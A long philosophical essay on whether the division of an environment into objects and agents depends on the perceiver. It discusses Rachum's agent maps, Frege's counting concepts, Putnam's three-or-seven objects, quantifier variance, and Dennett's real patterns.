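# How the division of the world into objects and agents depends on the perceiver

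## The claim and three ways to read it

Individuation means determining what counts as one thing, and so where it ends and how many there are. Philosophers have argued about it since Aristotle, mainly over material objects. It is also a practical matter for people who model animals, firms or software as agents, meaning things that choose actions to pursue a goal. The claim appears in both discussions that an environment exists whether or not anyone perceives it, but its division into objects or agents depends on who is perceiving it and for what purpose, so that one perceiver may see one thing where another sees many.

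Ram Rachum, who works on multi-agent reinforcement learning (a branch of AI research in which several programs learn by trial and reward in a shared setting), illustrates the claim with a company. Someone who reads that Microsoft is hiring thinks of Microsoft as a single agent that wants to grow and is recruiting people to do so. But a member of the hiring committee has to work out whether she wants the candidate as a colleague, where the candidate would take the team, and whether to press her own opinion or defer to the others in the room. For her, the candidate and each colleague are separate agents, and she will predict the meeting better by treating them that way than by thinking about what Microsoft wants.

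### Agent maps

In Rachum's account, "agent" is a model that people apply to a piece of matter to explain what it did and predict what it will do next. Applying the model to a fruit fly means drawing a line around the fly, with the agent inside and its world outside. Each line is an agent definition, and all the lines one person draws make up that person's agent map. Maps differ from person to person. One person sees a single-celled organism as an agent, while another sees it as a simple automaton. A person may also keep several maps and use whichever suits the occasion.

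Two maps can draw agents whose boundaries cross, a disagreement that no list of extra or missing agents would capture. Suppose one person's map has the Coca-Cola Company on it, and another's has the American people. The company's American employees belong to both agents, its employees abroad belong only to the company, and most Americans belong only to the nation. Neither agent contains the other, so splitting the company into its staff or merging it into something larger would not turn the first map into the second.

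For the same reason, the two could never be groups in one partition, which is a split of a set into groups that do not overlap and leave nothing out. A teacher who puts every pupil in a class into exactly one sports team has partitioned the class. Even with these restrictions, there are many ways to divide a set. Four people can be partitioned in fifteen ways, from a single group of four to four groups of one, and ten people in 115,975 ways. Nearly all of these partitions interest nobody, and much of the dispute over the claim is about how much of the narrowing is due to the world and how much to the perceiver.

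### Boundaries, counts, and who is doing the dividing

An agent's boundary assigns each part of a system to the agent or to its environment. To draw Microsoft's boundary, for example, someone has to decide whether it includes the contractors, and perhaps the laptops. Counting also requires a counting concept, such as "sock" or "pair", that specifies what to count. A drawer that holds twelve socks may also hold six pairs, so "how many?" has no answer until someone chooses a concept. The logician Gottlob Frege made this point about a pile of playing cards.

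Philosophers call such a concept a "sortal", a term John Locke coined in 1690. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on sortals, their most widely agreed feature is that they provide a criterion for what to count. The current entry includes other roles philosophers have given them, such as singling a thing out and determining when it persists. Persistence will matter below in the example of a strange kind of car.

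The two people in the Microsoft example also have different roles. The committee member is a perceiver, a system inside the world that senses it and acts on it. She has to notice a colleague's frown and respond to it. A dog crossing a road is also a perceiver. The newspaper reader is closer to a modeller, who describes a system from outside and chooses what to treat as one agent, such as an economist who writes down a single profit for all of Microsoft. The same person can be both, but perceivers often lack the modeller's freedom to choose. The economist could instead describe Microsoft as a hundred thousand agents, but people don't choose to see an oncoming bus as one object.

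Still, the two can face the same pressure to simplify. Work listed on Amin Memarian's page at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, takes a step towards a procedure called agent abstraction, which models a large group of low-level agents as a much smaller number of high-level ones. Although this may be convenient for the modeller, the stated reason is that agents themselves cannot make sense of a society of many agents one individual at a time, and have to recognise collective identities in it.

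### What stays put when the division changes

The claim does not make the world a product of perception. Microsoft's offices and payroll exist whichever map a reader draws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boundary* (2004) describes a similar view of things whose borders reflect human thought and practice. These things are objective independently of us, but their individuality depends on our choices, including what sort of thing they are and perhaps how long they last. The entry uses Frege's example of the North Sea, which is no less objective even though someone had to choose, arbitrarily, which part of the earth's water to give that name.

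The philosopher Barry Smith introduced two terms in 1995 for asking whether all boundaries are like that one. *Drawing Boundaries* (Smith, 2019) defines a "fiat" boundary as one that human demarcation creates, and a "bona fide" boundary as one that consists of a real physical discontinuity. The Mason-Dixon line between Maryland and Pennsylvania is a fiat boundary, while the edge of a black spot on white paper may be a bona fide one.

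A fiat boundary depends on people, but not necessarily on the person perceiving it. A driver who has never heard of the Mason-Dixon line still comes under different laws on crossing it. The same is true of manufactured things. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, an essay on artefacts, argues that things can really exist without being independent of minds or of our concepts. Microsoft depends on minds in the sense that it would not exist without people who work for it, trade with it and enforce its contracts, but it does not depend on the newspaper reader's mind. This makes a company a slightly awkward example for the claim, because the law has already partly settled what counts as one company before any particular perceiver considers it.

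### Three readings

"The division depends on the perceiver" can mean several things, and people who agree on the words may hold quite different views.

- **Weak reading:** perceivers differ in which objects or agents they represent.
- **Middle reading:** several divisions of the same environment are equally correct.
- **Strong reading:** there are no objects at all without a perceiver.

All three readings are compatible with an environment that exists independently of perceivers. That environment could contain ready-made objects, allow several divisions, or consist of stuff that nobody has yet divided. Its independent existence rules out the view that there is nothing outside minds to divide, but it gives no reason to choose one of the three readings over the others.

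The philosopher David Wiggins, quoted in *The Social Constructivist Debate* (2007), offers a comparison that fits the weak reading. The concepts we bring to experience determine what we can find there, just as the mesh of a net determines which fish we catch but not which fish are in the sea. Because this is a claim about perceivers, experiments can test it. An experimenter can show the same scene to two perceivers, or to one perceiver with two different tasks, and check whether the same units are tracked in both cases. The weak reading is false if all perceivers track the same units whatever their bodies and purposes, and true if they differ. Even if it is true, the world may still contain a definite set of objects, and a perceiver may be wrong about them. For example, a walker who sees a hedge as a single plant, where the gardener sees thirty, may simply be wrong.

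The middle reading denies that possibility of being wrong, at least for some pairs of perceivers. The usual argument for it starts from parity. Suppose a rival way of dividing up the world would help us understand the world and act in it as well as ours does. Then there is no reason to think its objects less real than ours, unless someone can step outside all such schemes and compare them with the world directly, and hardly anyone claims to be able to do that. Evidence for this reading would be a pair of divisions that perform equally well across everything their users want to explain and do. A case where one division misses something that another captures, and gains nothing in return, would count against it.

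Mountains give this reading modest support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account of vagueness on which there are many precisely bordered parcels of land around the summit of Everest, and our use of the name "Mount Everest" has not picked out one of them. Two surveyors who draw the foot of the mountain a few metres apart then need not disagree about any fact, and it is hard to see what would make one of them right.

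The reading becomes harder to accept as the rival divisions get stranger. Korman, in *Objects*, describes a trog, which consists of a dog and a tree trunk, and an incar, which looks just like a car in a garage but ceases to exist if its matter leaves the garage. Korman holds that there are dogs and tree trunks but no trogs or incars. If that is right, a perceiver who saw an incar vanish whenever a car left the garage would be mistaken, even if the mistake caused no practical trouble. Korman admits that the position is hard to defend. One family of arguments against it holds that people may believe in dogs and not in trogs because of how evolution and upbringing shaped them, in which case they would have believed this whether or not it was true. Such an argument removes a reason for trusting our own division, but it does not by itself show that a division that includes trogs is just as good.

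The middle reading needs more support than the Microsoft example provides. "Microsoft is one agent" and "Microsoft is many agents" together seem to say that a single thing is both one and many, depending on the viewer. Lowe (2003), in *Identity, Individuality, and Unity*, rejects that way of talking as incoherent. A thing can consist of many things without being many things. In Microsoft's case, there is a company and there are also its employees, and the reader and the committee member are attending to different items on one list. If so, their views don't conflict, and the example supports only the weak reading. The Coca-Cola case is no better evidence, since a single list can contain both a company and a nation that share some members.

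### Whether an agent definition can be wrong

Rachum claims that no definition of an agent is correct or incorrect, which is a stronger claim than that several definitions are equally correct. He compares an agent map to a frame of reference in Newtonian physics, where no frame is the one truly at rest. On this view, the remaining questions about a chunk of matter are who chooses to see it as an agent and why.

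This does not follow from the Microsoft example, which shows only that the one-agent view and the many-agent view serve different purposes. A road map and a geological map also serve different purposes, but a road map that puts a bridge in the wrong place is still wrong. By Rachum's own account, people use the agent model to explain and predict. Someone who treated two committee members, the coffee machine and a car in the street as one agent would explain and predict nothing by doing so. Rachum could reply that such a definition is useless rather than incorrect, because models are tools and tools are neither true nor false. That may be defensible, but it is a claim about models in general and needs its own argument. And once someone fixes a purpose, much about how to divide the world is no longer a matter of choice. Rachum holds that the finer division gives the committee member better predictions,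 and if it does, that is a fact about the committee that she could get wrong.

### No objects without a perceiver

George Berkeley held an early view similar to the strong reading. Lowe quotes him as writing that number "is entirely the creature of the mind". Berkeley observed that we call a window one and a chimney one, yet a house with many of both can equally be called one, and many houses make one city. (He also denied that material things exist outside minds, so he does not support the claim as a whole.) The observation is correct, and Frege accepted it but rejected the conclusion that number is subjective. It shows that the unit of counting depends on the counter's choice, but not that the windows don't exist until somebody counts them.

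A better argument for the strong reading starts from boundaries. People made the constellations by grouping stars. But a star is a swarm of particles with no continuous surface, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman concluded that we make stars in the same way, by collecting particles into one thing and deciding where it ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem for apples, trees and the coastline of Britain, whose length and location are hard to determine. If every boundary is fiat, meaning that it exists only because someone draws it, and a thing owes its individuality to its boundary, then individual things depend on whoever draws the lines. The weak step is the inference that there is no difference between a thing and its surroundings because there is no exact line between them. Particles are packed far more densely inside an apple than in the air around it, even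 when nobody is there to perceive an edge. A perceiver may therefore decide exactly where the apple ends without creating the difference in density that the boundary follows.

Lowe gives some reason to think that the idea of an environment with no individual things in it makes sense. Matter that was uniform and infinitely divisible would be neither one thing nor many, because each part of it would only be a smaller quantity of matter. It would have no number until someone chose a unit of measurement. Yet the matter in one bowl would be wholly distinct from the matter in another, so even this world would contain differences for a perceiver to respond to. Lowe adds that the actual world may well consist of indivisible atoms, in which case it already contains units.

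Experiments can settle the weak reading but not the strong one. If someone shows that a boulder rolled downhill in one piece before there were any animals, a defender of the strong reading will answer that "boulder" and "one piece" already belong to our way of dividing the hillside. The strong reading has to be judged indirectly, by whether our best explanations can do without unperceived objects and whether the position is coherent. The main objection to its coherence comes from McGinn, in *Amorphous Minds*. McGinn grants that some kinds of thing are human impositions, but asks what becomes of minds if the world is an amorphous lump until minds divide it. Since minds are parts of the world, either they belong to the lump and something else has to divide them out, or they were already divided from the rest.

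The objection applies with particular force to agents. Someone could be a realist about boulders and apples and hold the strong reading only for agents, on the ground that "agent" is only ever a model somebody applies. Rachum comes close to this view, and he notices that it is circular, because the people who decide what is an agent are agents themselves. He treats the circularity as part of the subject's charm. But if something is an agent only because someone draws a line around it, then the person drawing the line is an agent only because of another line, and it is unclear where the first line came from. One way to stop this regress is to hold that a perceiver senses and acts whether or not anyone classes it as an agent. That requires accepting that one division, between the perceiver and its surroundings, exists without anyone having drawn it.

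## A pack of cards and a world of three individuals

Gottlob Frege quoted Berkeley's remark about the window, the house and the city in *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (*The Foundations of Arithmetic*, 1884). He tried to explain how the remark could be right about counting without number being a product of the mind. His explanation covers many cases in which one person finds one thing and another finds several. A century later, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam described a tiny imaginary world that he thought no such explanation could cover.

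### What a number belongs to

Frege used a pack of playing cards to show that number isn't a property of things in the way that colour and weight are, even though "four" goes in front of a noun just as "red" and "heavy" do. Handing someone a stone and asking for its weight fully specifies the task, but if you hand them the pack and ask for its number, they can't tell whether to count the cards, the complete packs or the points that the cards are worth in the game of skat. (A skat pack has 32 cards worth 120 points, so the answer could be 32, 1 or 120.) *Handout for Week 3* (2025), a teaching handout on Frege's book, describes an ordinary deck as one deck, four suits, 52 cards and 208 corners.

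Colours are different. The leaves of a tree are green, and so is its foliage as a whole. But if the tree has a thousand leaves, neither a single leaf nor the foliage is a thousand. Frege concluded that if people can assign several numbers to a thing with equal right, none of those numbers really belongs to the thing itself.

John Stuart Mill had proposed that a number belongs to an aggregate and consists in the characteristic way the aggregate can be separated into parts. Frege replied that no single way is characteristic. A bundle of straw can be separated into single straws, into two smaller bundles, or into half-straws by cutting it through the middle. Things also don't need to form an aggregate to have a number. There is a number of blind people in the German Empire although nobody has assembled them, and a thousand grains of wheat are still a thousand after the farmer has sown them.

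Frege's own answer is that a statement of number is about a concept. An officer can truthfully say of the same soldiers both "here are four companies" and "here are 500 men". Neither the individual soldiers nor the group changes between the two statements. The officer has switched from the concept "company", which four things fall under, to the concept "man", which 500 things fall under. The clearest example is zero. Venus has no moons, so there is no moon or group of moons for zero to be a property of, but the concept "moon of Venus" still exists, and nothing falls under it.

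Frege then sketched what it takes for a number to belong to a concept F:

- 0 belongs to F if, whatever *a* may be, *a* does not fall under F.
- 1 belongs to F if something falls under F, and any *a* and *b* that both fall under it are the same thing.
- *n* + 1 belongs to F if some *a* falls under F, and *n* belongs to the concept "falls under F but is not *a*".

For example, the number of suits in a pack is four if, with spades set aside, three belongs to "suit other than spades", and so on down to zero. Frege decided that these clauses do not define the numbers, because they cannot be used to decide whether Julius Caesar is a number. But they show that counting uses a concept and a way to tell whether *a* and *b* are the same.

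A concept works for counting only if it marks off what falls under it and does not allow arbitrary division. "Letter in the word *Zahl*" (German for "number") separates each letter from the next, so it gives four. "Syllable in the word *Zahl*" applies to the whole word and to no part of it, so it gives one. "Red" gives no finite number, because a red thing can be cut up in endless ways and the pieces will still be red.

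### Why the count is a fact

In the handout's English version, Frege asks how we are to "curb the arbitrariness of our ways of regarding things". He confines it to the choice of concept. He says that people decide arbitrarily what to call a complete pack, and that nothing in the cards determines this. But once they have decided, they may discover that the cards in front of them form two complete packs, and they could have been wrong about that. The different numbers also no longer conflict, because they belong to different concepts. A single concept cannot have both 52 and 51, just as a surface cannot be blue and yellow all over.

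The North Sea example makes the same point about boundaries. If cartographers redraw the sea's borders, the old statement of its area remains true of the region it was about, but the same words now express a different statement, which may be false. Frege thought that a botanist who reports the number of a flower's petals is stating something as factual as its colour, and that neither depends on the botanist's whim.

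By "objective" Frege meant independent of our sensations and mental images, but not independent of reason, because to say what things are like apart from reason would be to judge without judging. His argument also depends on concepts being objective. He defended this by observing that "all whales are mammals" relates two concepts and is true or false whatever anyone pictures on hearing it. A reader who thinks that each mind has its own concepts will accept that the count is a fact once the concept is fixed, but will still hold that different minds fix different concepts.

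That would support the weak reading but not the strong one, on which there are no objects without a perceiver. Frege's remarks about a dog suggest why. He thought a dog must see another dog, its master and a stone it plays with as separate, self-contained things, just as we do, and would notice whether it had to fight off one dog or several. But he doubted that it was even dimly aware of what being bitten by one larger dog and chasing one cat have in common. If Frege is right, the dog divides up its surroundings without the concept of one. The rule that there is no count without a counting concept therefore leaves open whether there are things, or even perceived things, without such a concept.

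### Three objects or seven

Frege's method resolves a dispute whenever the two sides are using different counting concepts. If one player says "four" and another says "52", they find that they agree once they add the words "suits" and "cards". Putnam intended his case to be one that this method could not resolve.

Imagine a world that contains three individuals, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and suppose that none of them has parts. One person, whom Putnam named after the logician Rudolf Carnap, counts the objects in this world and gets three. The other is a Polish logician in the tradition of Stanisław Leśniewski, who worked out an exact theory of parts and wholes in the early twentieth century. The Polish logician holds that any two particulars have a sum, a further object that has both of them as parts. That gives seven objects:

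- x₁, x₂ and x₃
- x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃
- x₁ + x₂ + x₃

To form a sum, the logician goes through the individuals and includes or omits each one. With three individuals there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to do this, but one includes nothing, which leaves seven objects. (Some systems also accept a "null object" that is part of everything, which makes eight.) For *n* individuals the total is 2ⁿ − 1. If the individuals were the 52 cards of a pack, the logician would count 4,503,599,627,370,495 objects, including the pack itself, the four suits and every possible hand. The seven objects overlap, since x₁ is part of four of them, so they are not the groups of a partition.

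Like the Polish logician, Nelson Goodman and David Lewis hold that any collection of objects has a sum, however scattered the objects are (Rossberg 2008). One such sum consists of someone's right ear and the stars of the Big Dipper. They would also accept Korman's trog, the sum of a dog and a tree trunk.

Putnam concluded that there is no fact of the matter about how many objects his little world contains. There are three on one way of using "object" and "exist" and seven on the other, and nothing in the world makes either use the correct one. He called this conceptual relativity. It goes further than the idea that people with different purposes divide things differently, which the philosopher Axel Mueller explains is fairly uncontroversial because the conflict disappears once each description is tied to its own interest. Putnam claimed that even when people's interests are fixed, there may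 be more than one way to represent the same situation, none of which is the best.

This works only if the two descriptions are equivalent. Wagner, writing on the unity of Putnam's thought, says such descriptions have the same content and explanatory reach, so each can be translated into the other although they are not synonymous. Suppose x₁ is red and x₂ is black. The Polish logician can say that some object is partly red and partly black. The Carnapian recognises no such object but can describe the same situation by saying that one individual is red and another is black. Even "there are seven objects" can be translated as "there are seven ways to choose one or more of the three individuals".

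Putnam needs the middle reading, on which several divisions of one environment are equally correct. The weak reading is too weak for him because it allows that one of the two people counting is mistaken. The example doesn't support the strong reading, because both people start with the same three individuals and accept that these exist. In 1981 Putnam had written that objects do not exist independently of conceptual schemes, which sounds like the strong reading. But he later rejected the picture that usually goes with it, in which the world is a lump of dough and each way of talking is a cookie cutter. He asked what the parts of the dough are. Anyone who answers that they are the three individuals and all their combinations has already adopted the Polish logician's list, so the answer is not a neutral description.

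*Putnam and ontology, or what is conceptual relativity* notes that Putnam modified the doctrine several times. According to Wagner, he came to think it compatible with one form of metaphysical realism, the family of views on which the world is a certain way whatever we think about it.

The three-or-seven case passes the middle reading's test of equal performance, because someone who counts three objects and someone who counts seven can make the same predictions. But the test may be too easy to pass. The Fahrenheit and Celsius scales also perform equally well, and we don't conclude that there is no fact about how hot the water is.

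### Two languages for one world

The comparison with temperature scales suggests that the two counters don't disagree, because they mean different things by their words. The real Carnap held a view of this kind long before Putnam borrowed his name. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), Carnap argued that anyone who wants to talk about a new kind of entity has to introduce new ways of speaking, with their own rules, which he called a linguistic framework. People can then ask internal questions, which are questions within the framework, and answer them by logic or observation. For instance, Carnap counted "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" as a question internal to the ordinary language of observable things.

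An external question is about whether the entities as a whole are real. Realists say the world of things is real and subjective idealists say it isn't, and they have argued for centuries without settling the matter. Carnap thought they had framed the question wrongly. To be real in the scientific sense is to be an element of the framework, so it makes no sense to ask whether the framework itself is real. We can only make a practical choice about whether to use the framework's language. On Carnap's view, the answer to "how many objects are there?" in Putnam's world is three within one framework and seven within the other, and there is no answer outside both.

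How much this leaves up to the perceiver depends on what a framework is. *Carnapian frameworks* (Broughton, 2021) describes an influential reading by Matti Eklund, on which a framework is just a natural language, such as English, and an internal question is just a question asked in that language. On that reading, choosing a framework means choosing which language to speak. The choice is real, but it is about words, and it doesn't change what the world contains any more than switching from English to French would.

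Eli Hirsch has developed the same idea in more detail, calling it quantifier variance. (Quantifiers are expressions such as "there is" and "every".) In *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, Hirsch (2005) argues that typical philosophical disputes about which physical objects exist are merely verbal. He imagines communities that talk as the rival philosophers do. One follows Roderick Chisholm, who held that a thing cannot lose a part and still exist. Another follows Lewis, who held that an object is spread out in time and has earlier and later parts. Hirsch holds that each community speaks the truth in its own language. Similarly, he thinks two friends looking at the same drinking vessels don't disagree when one reports two cups and the other reports a cup and a glass.

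Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Quantifier Variance and Realism* describes his test, on which a dispute is verbal if each party ought to agree that the other speaks the truth in its own language. The test relies on a principle of charity, by which an interpreter should, other things being equal, prefer a reading that makes speakers right. The Carnapian has good reason to read the Polish logician charitably, because the logician isn't confused, makes no false predictions, and would agree that the translation into talk about red and black individuals describes the same situation.

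The Carnapian denies that the four sums exist, whatever they are called. If the two sides differed only over the word "object", he could agree that the sums exist and just not call them objects. So Hirsch has to say that the two sides use "there is" differently, which is a much stranger idea than using "cup" differently.

Logicians have found a difficulty here, known as the collapse argument, and Theodore Sider has worked on a new version of it. A simple version puts both uses into one language, as "there is-C" for the Carnapian and "there is-P" for the Polish logician, and has both follow the ordinary rules of logic. Suppose there is-P a thing that is partly red and partly black, and call it Bob. Then Bob is partly red and partly black, and the ordinary rules allow the step from this statement about a named thing to "there is-C a thing that is partly red and partly black". So everything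 that exists in the Polish sense also exists in the Carnapian sense, and there is only one sense after all. A defender of Hirsch can reply that the Carnapian's rule applies only to names from the Carnapian's own language, and "Bob" is not one of them. The reply seems fair, but it means that the two languages cannot be merged freely and that the defender needs a third way of talking to compare them.

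If Hirsch is right, whether the sentence "there are seven objects" is true depends on the speaker's language, but whether things exist does not. *Quantifier variance* illustrates this with Nihilese, the language of a tribe that denies the existence of composite objects. If we spoke Nihilese, the sentence "there are no tables" would be true when we said it, but our tables would not vanish. To infer that they would is to confuse what a sentence means with what it is about. So the strong reading does not follow from the three-or-seven case. The middle reading survives in a mild form. McGrath, in *Conciliatory Metaontology and the Vindication of Common Sense*, observes that if a dispute is verbal, that seems at first sight to be a reason to put all sides on an equal footing about the facts. The person who counts three objects and the person who counts seven are then both correct, but they no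 longer disagree, so the claim that both are correct is no longer surprising.

Hirsch also thinks we should settle such a question in English by looking at how English speakers talk. They accept tables and packs of cards and show no interest in the sum of somebody's nose and the Eiffel Tower. The Polish logician's list would therefore be too long in plain English, and the list of a Carnapian who extended his policy to real packs would be too short. Because this method depends on how a community speaks, we can learn little from it about how a dog, or any other perceiver without a word for "there is", divides its surroundings.

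### Only one of them is right

McGrath contrasts philosophers who make peace in this way with "fractious" opponents such as Sider and Peter van Inwagen. Van Inwagen replied to Putnam in 2002 that the argument was fundamentally unintelligible. Frege's clauses help show why someone might think so. Saying that there are exactly three objects requires little more than "there is", "not" and "the same": there is an *a*, a *b* and a *c*, no two of them are the same, and everything is the same as one of the three. This statement doesn't use the word "object", whose meaning is the most obvious one to vary. If "there is" and "the same" each have a single meaning, the Polish logician has asserted what the Carnapian denies, and one of them is mistaken.

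Putnam would answer that this assumes "there is" has a single meaning, which he disputes. His side can also explain the second meaning by translation, as with the red and black individuals. But a follower of van Inwagen can reply that if "there is an object that is partly red and partly black" only ever means that one individual is red and another is black, then the Polish logician is just talking about three individuals in a roundabout way, and there were never seven objects.

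Van Inwagen's own view is more radical than either counter's. He holds that things compose a further object only when their activity makes up the life of an organism. There are people, tigers and trees, and there are partless bits of matter, but strictly speaking there are no tables or packs of cards. What we call a table is many such bits arranged in the shape of a table. On this view, Putnam's world contains three objects, assuming that the three individuals do not together make up a living organism. Perceivers may go on seeing tables and packs, and the arrangements they respond to are real, but seeing a table does not make it one thing, so only the weak reading remains.

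Sider accepts more of Hirsch's picture but still rejects its conclusion. He grants for the sake of argument that "exists" has many candidate meanings, and that "scattered objects exist" is true on some and false on others. In what he calls the naturalness argument, he denies that the candidates are all on a par, because one may fit the structure of the world better than the others. He imagines a universe full of fluid, red on one side of a plane and blue on the other. Observers ignore the colours and divide the universe along a different plane, set at an angle to the first, with one word for each side. They say nothing false, but they seem to be missing something, since the fluid changes at the first plane and not at theirs. If "there is" can fail in the same way, then someone counting objects may speak truly in his own language and still have a worse language than another person who counts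 them differently.

On this view the middle reading splits in two, because the two counts can be equally true, each in its own language, without being equally good descriptions of what there is. Perceivers can still divide the world as suits them, but how good their division is depends on what the world is like.

The reply gives little help in telling which counter has the better language. In the fluid example anyone can see where the colour changes, but in Putnam's world the two descriptions make exactly the same predictions, so there is nothing further to look at. Economy favours counting three objects, since the sums explain nothing that the individuals don't already explain. Sider himself defended the existence of all sums in 2001 and argued in 2013 that there are no composite objects at all. He may well have been right to change his mind, but no observation could have shown that he was.

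Putnam's Carnapian accepts no sums of individuals and his Polish logician accepts all of them, but any perceiver is selective. A card player, for example, picks out a pack and four suits and ignores more than four quadrillion other combinations of cards. Putnam doesn't say how the individuals in his world behave, so nobody there has a reason to prefer some sums to others. If x₁ and x₂ always moved together while x₃ moved separately, a creature living there would have good reason to keep track of x₁ + x₂ but no reason to track x₁ + x₃.

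## A chair on a floor and a pattern on a grid

Putnam's three individuals don't do anything, but in ordinary surroundings only some collections of matter hold together. If you drag a chair across a room, the seat, back and legs move together while the floorboards stay where they are. Differences like this are the best evidence that the world limits how perceivers can usefully divide it.

### Why the chair comes away from the floor

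Strong chemical bonds hold the wood of a chair leg together. Where the leg stands on the floor, few atoms of the two surfaces are close enough to attract each other, and those that are do so only weakly. According to the argument from bond strength, anyone who measured all these links would find a gap in strength between those inside the chair and those joining it to the floor, whatever concepts they started with.

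Getting from a gap to a division requires a threshold. Suppose that Putnam's three individuals are linked, with a strength of 100 between x₁ and x₂, 2 between x₂ and x₃, and 1 between x₁ and x₃. If we ignore every link weaker than the threshold, any threshold above 2 and up to 100 leaves two pieces: x₁ with x₂, and x₃ alone. A perceiver has to choose the threshold, but almost any choice between 1 and 100 gives this division. Connections between everything, such as gravity, don't remove the division, because adding 1 to every link would leave the strong link just as far ahead of the weak ones.

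A more radical objection is that separation belongs to models and not to the world. Anyone who claims that the gap would exist without modellers uses a model to do so, and nobody can check the claim without one. That is true, but it applies equally to the claim that there is an environment at all, which both sides accept. The objection's proponents may also grant that models that include separate things predict better than models that don't. If so, something about the chair and the floor must explain the better predictions.

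If screws hold a chair's legs on, there are no strong bonds between the legs and the seat, so by bonds alone the chair is a seat, four legs and some screws. Gluing the chair to the floor may eliminate the gap between them. Someone moving furniture cares how hard things are to pull apart, and the threshold depends on how hard they can pull. The strengths of the links don't depend on the perceiver, but the perceiver's body and task determine which links count as weak.

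Von Bülow (2022), in *Agent-oriented Metaphysics of the Manifest Image*, similarly separates what is objectively there from what the perceiver decides. On his view, a "pocket of contrasting structure" is objectively there, meaning a roughly connected region whose physical make-up contrasts with its surroundings. The perceiver decides, according to its interests, what kind of thing to treat the pocket as. Someone who wants an icicle for its water can regard it as the same water after it melts, but for someone who wants to poke holes in the snow with it, the icicle is gone. The two can agree on where the icicle's edges are and still disagree about how long the thing will last.

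### Why perceivers agree

Bonds help explain why people agree about chairs, but people also agree about agents, which have no special chemistry. John Wentworth, a researcher who studies how minds form concepts, discusses this in *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* The title refers to the repeated evolution of crab-shaped animals from different ancestors. Since the ancestors were different, biologists need to explain the crabs' similarities rather than their differences.

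Wentworth thinks the same is true of agents. He accepts Dennett's view that calling something an agent means taking a certain stance towards it, which explains why people sometimes disagree about what is an agent. But this makes it surprising that they agree so much, since almost everyone treats humans as agents and rocks as something else. Babies must also divide a scene much as adults do before they learn the words for what is in it, because they can learn roughly what a word means from one to three examples. If a baby had no prior idea of how to divide the scene, "dog" might mean the dog, its front half, or the dog together with the rug, and three examples would not rule out all the alternatives.

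Wentworth suggests that the world has a structure that people recognise because recognising it helps with many different goals. A reader of his post gave the example of an orange, which has a rind and contains molecules that we can use for energy. Someone who refused to treat oranges as things would miss out on something useful, and oranges are useful partly because of a fact about the oranges themselves. Wentworth agreed, but he also warned that people may agree with each other less than they appear to. "Consciousness", for instance, seems to mean very different things to different people. He recommends asking people for examples instead of definitions, because they are bad at describing their own concepts.

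Agreement among humans is limited evidence about the things themselves, because human perceivers are not very independent of one another. They have similar eyes and brains, need similar food, and copy each other. Everyone in a community uses the same sounds for "orange", although nothing about the fruit makes those sounds necessary, and a community could come to share some of its divisions in the same way. Another reader of the post pointed to a pressure on almost any perceiver, whether human, animal or AI. Storing information takes energy, and perceivers can save energy by grouping things together and discarding detail. This could produce agreement even if there were nothing special about the things being grouped, though the reader admitted that it does not explain why the world contains systems that such shortcuts fit.

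Better evidence would come from perceivers that have little in common. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. It tracks the concentration of sugar over time and keeps swimming while the concentration is rising. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles in place and sets off in a random direction. If you drop a sugar cube into a tray of these bacteria, they will soon converge on it. A child would find the cube too, despite having almost nothing in common with the bacteria except wanting sugar.

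But the bacterium can reach the sugar without picking out a cube. On von Bülow's account, an organism like this represents only something like "sugar in that direction", with no object involved. The child and the bacterium both respond to the fact that there is more sugar in one part of the tray than in another, but only the child divides the tray into a cube and its surroundings. Two perceivers can therefore meet the same need by responding to the same real difference, without dividing the world into the same objects.

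Convergence is evidence for real structure, because needing sugar doesn't put sugar in the tray, and it would be hard to explain how a strategy could work everywhere by luck. But it doesn't show that the structure is already divided into the units people use. Agreement among perceivers with different needs would be stronger evidence, though most of the examples in Wentworth's post involve only humans.

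### Descriptions shorter than the data

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offered a way to test whether a pattern is real without relying on agreement. He used six frames, each with 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program printed alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots along each row, making five black bars, and then added random noise. The noise ranged from 1 per cent in the clearest frame to 50 per cent in one that looks like pure static.

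Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, or 900 yes-or-no answers. Dennett calls this list the bit map. The clearest frame takes fewer bits to send if you describe the bars and then list the exceptions. The exceptions are one per cent of the 900 dots, or nine dots, and ten bits are enough to identify any dot, so listing them takes about 90 bits. The saving shrinks as the noise increases. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, even the most efficient code needs about 730 bits on average for the exceptions, and at 50 per cent describing the bars saves nothing.

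By Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if there is a description of the data more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A sender can't meet this definition by calling a frame "F" and transmitting one letter, because the code has to work for every possible frame, and there are so many that the longest names would take as many bits as the bit map.

On this definition, a pattern can exist in the data without being noticed, because noticing it depends on the perceiver. Human eyes are good at detecting edges, so people see the bars at once. If someone rewrote one of the noisier frames as a string of digits and letters, most people would see no pattern in it. Dennett adds that creatures with different senses or interests might easily see patterns that exist in the data but are invisible to us.

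He then describes two people, Jones and Brown, who find different patterns in the same dots and bet on what comes next. Jones uses the plain bars and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but works much harder on each prediction. Jones can place more bets in the same time, and both get rich. Each pattern is real, and which is better depends on how much a wrong bet loses and how much work a prediction takes.

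The same trade-off appears in an example about animals that Dennett takes from the philosopher William Wimsatt. A bird that eats insects tracks them one at a time, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants. To the anteater, "ant" is more like "porridge" than like a thing to be caught. Both animals eat insects, so different needs don't explain why they divide their food differently. Presumably, following each ant would take the anteater a lot of effort, and it would hardly eat any better.

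Dennett goes further and argues that two patterns could be equally real even though their users disagree about what is pattern and what is noise. The users would sometimes make opposite predictions, each would be right some of the time, and no deeper fact would settle which pattern was correct. This supports the middle reading better than Putnam's three individuals do, because descriptions that make different predictions cannot simply be translations of each other. But the case is imaginary, and Dennett grants that in many real cases one description may eventually turn out to extend better to new data. He claims only that this need not always happen.

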